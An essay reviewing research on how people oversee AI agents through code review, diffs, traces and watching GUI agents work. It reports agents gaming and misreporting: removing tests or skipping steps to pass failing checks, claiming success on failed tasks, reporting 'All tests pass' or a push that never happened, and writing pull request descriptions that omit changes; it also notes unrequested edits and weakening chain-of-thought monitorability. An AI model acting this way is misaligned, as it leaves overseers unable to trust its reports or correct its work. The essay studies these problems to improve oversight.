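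Everyone in these experiments reviewed code as text. The other review studies discussed here also vary the size of a change, the order of its files or the instructions, and none compares text with a workbook or with watching a screen. The studies show how much reviewers miss even when the fault is in front of them, but they can't show that people catch more faults in text than in other formats. To test that, researchers could plant the same wrong fee in a configuration file, a workbook and an admin page, and count how many reviewers notice it in each.

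### Files at the bottom of the list

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. For *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier got more comments. This held after they controlled for factors such as the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test.

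They then ran an experiment with 106 developers to see whether a file's position also affects which faults people find. Each participant reviewed five short files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. For half of the participants, the two faulty files swapped places. One fault denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, although a comment in the code said they should get 10%. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the UK.

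The odds of finding the discount fault were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half of reviewers would find it in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. Participants also had the last file on screen for less time than the first. But the position of the shipping fault made no difference. Fregnan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that position can matter, but not that it always does. Duerschmid also mentions an experiment by Baum and colleagues that was inconclusive about whether order affects the efficiency of review.

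In company projects, a file's position in the review seems to have a real but small effect on how many comments it gets. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) studied reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by their employer, JetBrains. They found a correlation of −0.121 between a file's position and its share of the comments. A correlation of −1 would mean that comments always decrease down the list, and 0 would mean that there is no such trend.

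The largest recent study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), covers 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counts a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix to it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of those in position 30. The difference is small, and the measure is rough. It identifies bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, and it marks more than half of all files as buggy, so it probably includes a lot of routine follow-up work.

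Their more useful finding is that each extra file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file gets a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, ten extra files lower the odds by about 60%. An agent can easily change ten extra files, and the file with the wrong fee is then much less likely to get a comment.

### Does reviewed code have fewer faults later?

*Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) describes a 2014 study of open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues. Parts of the software were less likely to need fixes after release if they had higher review coverage, the share of changes that someone has reviewed, and more likely to need them if few people took part in reviews.

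Bavota and Russo studied commits in Android, LibreOffice and the numerical computing program Scilab. For each bug fix, they traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had last changed them. In LibreOffice, 5.6% of unreviewed commits led to a later fix, compared with 2.8% of reviewed ones. The odds of a later fix were at least twice as high for unreviewed commits in all three projects. Size doesn't explain the LibreOffice result, because the reviewed commits there were slightly larger on average.

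However, these commits were not assigned to review at random. Careful developers may be more likely to ask for review, and people may write better code when they know a colleague will read it. The second effect would be a benefit of review even if the reviewer found nothing, but there is little reason to expect an agent to respond the same way.

The link with later defects also looks weaker on a second analysis. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeats the work of McIntosh and colleagues, using their data and new data from Google's Chrome browser, but doesn't reproduce the effect of participation. A model that predicted defects from a module's size, past defects and number of authors did almost as well without review data as with it. Review may still affect defects even if it predicts them weakly, but a project can't infer much about its remaining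 faults from how many people took part in its reviews.

Comments are no better a guide. Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed a fix had 12% higher odds of having received a comment, or 17% after adjusting for pull request size. Reviewers may have commented on files that seemed risky without finding the actual fault. The study also found that later fixes were least common in pull requests of about ten files and more common in very small and very large ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that developers often make small changes to files that are already causing trouble, which would need more fixes however well they were reviewed.

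## Do people catch the faults in changes written by agents?

The person who checks an agent's change is often the one who asked for it. They know what the change is for, which should help, but they haven't written any of the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people in this position find an agent's faults.

### An experiment with silent defects

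Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions, each with a brief listing its requirements. Participants could read and change the agent's code in an editor, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent about it. Before handing in a function, they had to get it past automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

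The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was right, and each participant met three conditions twice:

| Condition | The agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a less obvious requirement or fails on an unusual input | Pass |
| Blatant defect | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that explains the problem |

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they gave a 4 or a 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed it, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the code is right.

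All of this code was readable text. Participants saw it in an editor rather than as a diff, but a diff would have shown much the same lines because the agent was filling in one function at a time. In the four-step chain, p₁ was 1, but P was only 0.39.

Some defects were much harder to find than others. One function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's version used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged classes when one started just as the other ended. Only one of 12 people fixed this. Another function added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people fixed that. A different set of defects could easily have given a figure well above or below 39%.

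People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and repairing a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower checking would catch more. People who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers also recorded gaze and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished catches from misses.

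### Most people checked, but many checked the wrong thing

Few participants simply trusted the automatic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Silent defects with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
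| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop-off came early, with 23 attempts in which people ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to "check" its work. Even a sensible test could miss a defect. Testing the billing function with a cancelled charge would have given the right answer, because the defect affected only refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero, would have exposed the defect.

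When people saw evidence that revealed the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 attempts. The hard part was thinking of what might be wrong, which a readable format doesn't do for them.

People improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds, but chose better what to check in the second. One said the results had made them think there might be "a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work rarely learn so quickly what they missed, so the first-round rate of 28% may be closer to the rate in ordinary conditions.

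Programming skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One, whose tool had cited an article that didn't exist, said the failure "snapped me out of it". The researchers used the blatant defects to test whether this kind of alertness lasts.

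Overall, the blatant defects made no difference to how often participants fixed silent ones. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the blatant one in a round and 40% of those that came after. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came straight after the blatant one, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If alertness really fades after one correct result, people who review a mostly reliable agent will seldom be alert.

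This evidence is thin. The 11 attempts came from six people, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it held up after adjusting for task difficulty. The counts also add up to 13 fixes in 35 attempts (37%), while the 40% reported for the same attempts would require 14 fixes. If the missing fix belongs to the group of 11, that group's rate doubles.

The experiment used short exercises with planted defects, and at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Professional reviewers who know their project might do better, but they also face changes that run across many files, which would make the defects harder to find. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of the share of faults people catch in a working agent's changes.

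### How developers check code they didn't write

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents daily.

Several people described feeling distant from code they hadn't written. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another wanted to change something as small as a font size, but first spent "quite a bit of time" working out the agent's code.

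When developers asked an agent to fix one thing, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. A diff against the previous revision should shorten that second review by showing which lines changed, but it won't show whether unchanged functions still work with the new code.

To keep up, the developers relied on shortcuts:

- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
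- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Others were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Many developers allowed more freedom for prototypes than for established products.

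These were heavy users at well-resourced companies who mostly gave agents small tasks, and the agents of mid-2025 were much weaker than today's. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, but they also produce larger changes, which could make the shortcuts more tempting.

Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. But the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the automatic checks, and one participant said he had assumed his solution was correct because it passed. GitHub's 2026 guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, warns that some agents get past failing checks by removing tests or skipping steps. These edits appear in the diff, so the guide advises reviewers to look for them first. It also recommends asking for a new test that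 fails on the old code, which at least shows that the test can detect the problem.

Developers say they are stricter with agents than with people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's.

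People may behave differently in practice. The same paper summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity did, making developers accept more incorrect revisions.

### How many agent pull requests does a person review?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular GitHub projects. The data come from AIDev, a public collection that several other studies also use. 61.4% of the pull requests had no recorded review, and 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

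In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, which doesn't suggest that people neglect agents' work in particular. The low overall figure probably reflects which projects use agents heavily. People also sometimes approve a change without leaving a comment, which the study counts as unreviewed. An auditor couldn't tell from the record whether anyone had looked at those changes either.

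The kind of participation did differ. Among pull requests with a recorded review, 25% of those written by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those written by agents. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. The other comments weren't necessarily thorough, since the study counts even a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

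### Why acceptance doesn't measure correctness

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied the same 33,596 pull requests and found that projects had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Since 61.4% of the pull requests had no recorded review and only 28.5% were unmerged, projects must have merged at least 32% without a recorded review.

Merge rates varied from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex. These rates don't reliably measure how often each agent's code was correct, because people may give the two agents different jobs, or look over one agent's work before opening a pull request and the other's only afterwards.

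Larger changes were less likely to be merged, even after adjusting for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the change. Getting at least one review had the strongest link with merging, while adding tests had no independent link. These associations may not be causal, since reviewers may choose to spend time on changes that already look promising.

Nachuma and Zibran read the discussions of 60 pull requests, half of them unmerged, to see why projects turned changes down. Of the 30 unmerged requests, ten failed over disagreements about design and seven because the solution was incomplete. Only two failed mainly because the code was incorrect or its tests failed. Others broke project policy, or the discussion stalled. A maintainer can reject correct code that the project doesn't want, or merge code with a fault that nobody noticed. All 43 missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me* would have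 counted as accepted work.

The focus of a change matters as well as its size, because a reviewer has to work out what each part is for. GitHub's guide suggests asking for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files, or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. The guide gives no measurements to support the limit of five.

What happens after a merge would be a better guide to correctness, but it is hard to measure. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) looked at later changes that referred back to an agent's pull request. In a sample of 125 such references by people, 30% were to fix the agent's work and 9% were to undo it. But only 4.2% of the agents' pull requests had any later reference, so these percentages aren't error rates. People also undo changes for other reasons, such as a redesign, so Nachuma and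 Zibran decided against using reversals to measure faults.

### Descriptions that don't match the diff

A reviewer usually reads the description of a pull request before the diff, and agents write their own. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. They gave each one a consistency score,

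s = 0.3 × s₁ + 0.4 × s₂ + 0.3 × s₃,

where s₁ reflects whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, s₂ whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and s₃ whether its wording fits the type of task. A description that mentions new tests would lose points on s₂ if no test file had changed.

The researchers classed 406 pull requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent because they scored below 0.61. The share ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. The researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the score were false alarms, and that it had missed 45% of the real mismatches.

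The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code lacked. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and another 18.8% had only generic or unfinished text. Many of the false claims should be easy to catch, since the paper's first tip for reviewers is to check that the diff isn't empty. Projects accepted only 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others.

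An omission is more worrying than an empty diff, because a reviewer who trusts the description won't know to look for anything else. The figures for Cursor, another coding agent, suggest that reviewers may miss omissions. Omissions made up 53% of its mismatches, and projects accepted 68% of its highly inconsistent pull requests, against 73% of the rest. With only 31 inconsistent pull requests, that gap could easily be chance. Reviewers may also have noticed the changes missing from the descriptions and liked them.

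A diff is the natural remedy for both problems because it lists the changes even when the description is wrong. But it helps only if people compare it with the description, and some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read the summary so they could spend less time on the code.

### New code that repeats old code

Some faults in agents' changes come from failing to reuse existing code. Suppose a project already has a function that checks email addresses, and an agent writes another one under a different name. The new function may work, but if someone later fixes a mistake in one of the two, the other may still have it.

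Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how often this happens. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions which do similar things get similar lists. For each pull request, they compared every new function f with every existing function g and kept the highest similarity:

redundancy = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g)),

where v(f) and v(g) are the two lists and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A separate tool removed functions that someone had only moved or renamed.

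The average score was 0.2867 for agents, 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people. The score measures only the closest match in each pull request, so it doesn't mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the number of functions a pull request adds, although adding more functions gives more chances of a close match. All 617 pull requests came from one Python project, crewAI, so results may differ in other projects.

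Ordinary measures of code quality wouldn't have revealed the problem. Across 3,858 pull requests in Python projects, agents and people added similar numbers of lines, and their code was similarly complex. The diff shows the new function but not the old one, which is in an unchanged file, so a reviewer has to remember the old function or search for it.

Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments. Comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust, and were more often neutral or joyful. They were also more often sad, which doesn't quite match the paper's summary that reviewers were "more neutral or positive". The model was trained on general English, so it may misclassify technical discussion. The researchers suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may instead see little reason to get angry with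 a machine.

GitHub's guide claims more than the paper does. It says reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code, which the study didn't measure. It also mentions more technical debt (work that a project will have to redo later) per change, but the study measured only redundancy and inferred the rest.

### What is different when the author is an agent

People also write plausible code with hidden faults, and reviewers miss many of those too. No study described here compares reviewers checking an agent's work with reviewers checking a colleague's, using the same faults and otherwise equal conditions. But there are reasons to expect some differences.

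An agent's code tends to look finished. Experienced reviewers can often tell from clumsy code or an apologetic comment that a colleague was unsure, but an agent may write a wrong function as neatly as a right one. GitHub's guide gives examples of such faults, including a missing permission check in code that no test covers.

Agents also produce more to review. According to the guide, one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught a silent defect spent nearly 11 minutes on one short function. At that pace, reviewing one such function from each of a dozen sessions would take over two hours, and real sessions usually produce more than one.

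Diffs may help most with unrequested edits. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after a long session an agent starts doing "things I didn't even ask". The mistaken Belgian fee is an unrequested edit, and a reviewer who knows the instruction can spot it without understanding much of the code.

The reasons for an agent's change are much harder to recover. A reviewer can ask a human author why they chose one approach over another. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier studies to list 11 things that reviewers want to know, and concluded that five are harder to learn when an agent is the author: whether the change was necessary, whether it should be split up, what evidence shows that it works, whether the description matches the code, and which parts came from AI. People are also less sure whom to ask. In the survey by Rahman,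 Alam and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, twice the share who named it for human-written ones.

Some of the missing information is in the agent's trace, which records the files it read, the attempts it abandoned and the tests it ran. Raw traces are often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues propose putting a short summary of the trace beside the diff, with every item pointing to the step it came from. The summary would label the agent's stated reasons as its own explanation, and would show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was written by the agent. They haven't yet tested this with reviewers, but they plan to give people the diff alone, the raw trace or the summary, and count how often each group approves an incorrect change.

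## Is it easier to oversee an agent by watching it use a screen?

A person can follow a GUI agent as it works, because it uses the same pages and buttons that people use. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, argue that this makes it more transparent than an agent that sends commands directly to software through an API (application programming interface). In their example, a user asks for a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An API agent can create the meeting with a single call, and the user typically sees only the result. A GUI agent opens the calendar, fills in the fields and clicks save, so a user who notices a wrong date can stop it before it saves the meeting.

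### The case for the screen

The argument is strongest for people who don't program. The owner of the online shop may never have seen a YAML file but probably knows the admin page well. The page shows each fee next to a country's name, perhaps with a note on when the new price takes effect. The owner could understand little of a diff, even one that lists every change correctly.

Watching also lets people step in before an action takes effect, which matters when nobody can undo it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing irreversible actions, such as emails or payments, after they happen isn't enough if they carry an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A pull request also allows review in advance, but only for changes that can wait in a file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends controls for GUI agents including a preview of the plan, a confirmation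 before irreversible steps, and a way to pause the agent or take over.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test their argument on users, and they compare a visible GUI agent with an API agent that doesn't show its calls. But software can show a call before running it, and one line with the date, time and length of a meeting may be easier to check than a dozen clicks. They also rate GUI agents as less reliable and harder to secure, because an agent with access to the whole screen may press a button that deletes something. A person overseeing a GUI agent therefore has more to watch for.

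### Three studies of people checking a GUI agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject irreversible actions. One side of the interface describes each step in words, and the other shows the live browser and saved screenshots.

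In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

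These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they include errors that people noticed but couldn't fix. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time.

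A trace can mislead a user even when the screen shows what really happened, as it did in the one failed pizza order. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and according to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The agent was slow, and eight of the 12 participants said they would rather do something else and check its work afterwards than sit and watch. Being able to interrupt an agent is of little use to someone who isn't watching it. Nine participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive.

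The second study therefore looked at finished runs and tested three ways to summarise them. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Seeing how an agent works can also make a wrong result more convincing. Several participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

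For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread of the data:

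g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S.

Here M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₂ is the average with the ordinary trace, S is the standard deviation, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the ordinary trace. S was about 61.7 seconds, so the effect is −41.2 / 61.7 = −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface.

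| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no difference. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and only just. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent even though several came from the same person.

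The new interface raised accuracy only slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The paper's figures imply that the whole gain came from people wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. With either interface, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11, but they felt surer of themselves with the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this confidence came from the green ticks beside each requirement, which followed the agent's trace even when the trace was wrong. They also note that people could redo a task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

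### Watching while the agent works

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to live watching, from a study of 22 people on 16 mock websites. Each site had one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the cart. Participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's GUI agent, on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause or skip the recordings and object to Operator's actions, but they could not take over.

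On ten of the sites, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. On two they avoided it less often, and on the other four everyone avoided it either way. The paper's count of 14 sites where supervision helped seems to include these ties. Two thirds of the people who worked alone failed to avoid the pre-ticked box, compared with only a fifth of the supervisors. Part of the improvement came from supervisors stopping the task whenever Operator did something unexpected, which avoided the manipulation but left the task unfinished.

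However, this compares supervisors with people working alone, so it doesn't show how much supervisors add to what the agent would do by itself. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. These rates are rough, with about 11 people per site, but they suggest that stopping to ask protects against manipulation only when the person gives a good answer.

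Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator chose, and one "did not even see other ones". Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and the browser, which often made them miss actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent made a choice. A shop owner watching an agent edit the Austrian fee would probably be looking at the Austrian box.

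The form of supervision may matter more for preventing faults than for catching them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising a GUI agent, with 48 people on the live web. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to stop a visible problematic action as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed.

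Confirmation prompts are meant to mark such moments, but they are often written at the wrong level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a step. The shop owner would approve "update the delivery fees" without learning anything about Belgium.

### What agents say about their own work

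People who don't watch the agent or read its trace see only its closing message. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a GUI agent on 361 desktop tasks, and it failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures and never declared that it had failed. The trace sometimes showed problems that the closing message left out. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it was "going in circles" before it reported the task as done.

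Reports by coding agents leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used such agents, comparing the agent's stated plan and final report with the log of tool calls recorded by the surrounding software. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This is less alarming given that a typical session had 59 actions and nobody wants a report that lists them all. But reports left out almost as much when the developer didn't later have to correct the agent's code, so a thin report isn't a sign that the code needs correcting.

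The order of events in a report also tends to drift towards the plan when the agent hasn't followed it. To measure this, the researchers reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six broad kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the same quantity that diff programs use to match lines:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|,

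where |R| is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests and reports all three steps. The whole report matches the plan and two thirds of it matches the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

The median score was zero, so reports don't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents strayed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the relationship. Six kinds of action are too few to show which details are false, so the examples that the researchers checked by hand are more useful for that. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, and another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, though the log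 contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't infer any intent to deceive. They didn't study GUI agents, but Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that those agents' reports are no more reliable.

A trace may also contain the model's written reasoning, which can explain a puzzling click, but this reasoning is becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their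 reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both are imperfect measures, but OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

This is less of a problem for a diff or a log of clicks and tool calls, because the software around the agent produces both whatever the model writes. But neither explains why the agent did what it did.

### A list of steps or a comparison of results

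A trace and a diff also record different things. The trace lists the agent's actions, usually with some screenshots. The diff compares the state of the shop's systems before and after those actions, but only the part contained in the compared files. It leaves out anything the agent does outside those files, and anything it does and then undoes. A trace can include all of that, but the reader has to work out the final result from the steps, and some effects may never have appeared on the screen.

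Suppose the shop's agent changes the fees on the admin page, and the owner has both a trace and a comparison of all the fees before and after:

| What happens | Trace | Comparison of fees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent types 7 for Belgium as well as Austria | Shows it, among many other steps | Shows both changes |
| The agent saves 70 for Austria, then corrects it to 7 | Shows both saves | Shows only 5 becoming 7 |
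| The agent emails customers the wrong fee | Shows the email | Shows nothing |
| The page stores both countries as one group, so editing Austria also changes Belgium | Shows only the Austrian edit | Shows both changes |
| The save fails without an error message | Shows a click on "save" | Shows that nothing changed |

Customers who ordered while the fee was 70 euros have a legitimate complaint, but the comparison of fees doesn't show it. If the agent had edited a file and opened a pull request, customers would never have seen the 70-euro fee, because only the final version would have taken effect. A pull request wouldn't have stopped the email, though. For harmful steps that don't appear in the final file, the owner needs the trace or, better, a way to block them in advance.

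The linked countries and the failed save are examples of hidden application state, which affects what the software does but isn't visible on the screen. Unsaved drafts, active filters and the logged-in account can cause similar trouble. Screenshots can also miss a warning that appears briefly, because GUI agents often capture the screen only every few seconds. Comparing the stored fees catches a wrong result whatever caused it, provided that the comparison covers the right fees.

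A trace gets longer with each step the agent takes, while a diff gets longer as more content changes. If the agent takes 60 clicks to find and change one fee, the diff is far quicker to check. If it runs one command that raises 3,000 prices by a tenth, a reviewer may learn more from the command, and can then check a sample of the diff to see whether it worked.

Someone can watch an agent use the shop's admin page and, if the software can export the fees, also compare them before and after the agent's work.

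None of the studies reported here gives people the same faulty work as a trace and as a diff to see which helps more. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study caught 54% of wrong answers from a trace, and those in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 39% of silent defects in code. But the first group only had to judge whether an answer was right, and half of the answers were wrong, while the second group had to find a defect and repair it. Those differences could account for the whole gap.

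## What should an agent hand over when the work is a document, spreadsheet or slide deck?

A shop owner who asks an agent for a report on delivery costs wants pages that are easy to read, with headings, tables and perhaps a chart. Versions are usually easiest to compare as plain text in short lines, but few people would choose to read ten pages of that. The source of a finished page may be full of layout code or may not be text at all, which makes versions harder to compare.

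### The dispute over Markdown and HTML

Programmers publicly debated this conflict in May 2026. Markdown marks headings, lists and tables with a few ordinary characters, so people can read its source directly. HTML, the language of web pages, can also hold diagrams, colours and buttons, but tags clutter its source. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding agent, argues for asking agents for HTML in the company's *Using Claude Code* (2026). Shihipar tends not to read Markdown files of more than 100 lines and can't get colleagues to read them either. As agents took on more work, Shihipar had also begun to read their plans less closely, and found that pages with tabs, tables and illustrations helped. For code review, Shihipar suggests asking for a page that shows the diff with margin notes and findings coloured by severity.

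Shihipar concedes that Markdown often uses fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, but says the difference is hardly noticeable now that a model can take in a million of them. Willison's post, also titled *Using Claude Code* (2026), says Markdown became a habit when GPT-4 had a limit of 8,192 tokens. Shihipar's post made Willison reconsider that habit, especially for output.

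InfoQ's *Anthropic Lead* lists the main objections to HTML: the source is harder to read, pages can contain unsafe code, they use more tokens, and they work less well with Git's diffs. In the Hacker News thread on Shihipar's post, one commenter wanted to edit a specification by hand, and another found it harder to give precise feedback on a plan in HTML. A third, who likes HTML memos, had to build a commenting tool because colleagues kept asking for one. Another objected that agents write too much, and that making long text easier to read solves the wrong problem. Ronacher (2025) had already written in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that he feels more in control when the plan is a file he can read and edit before the agent acts on it.

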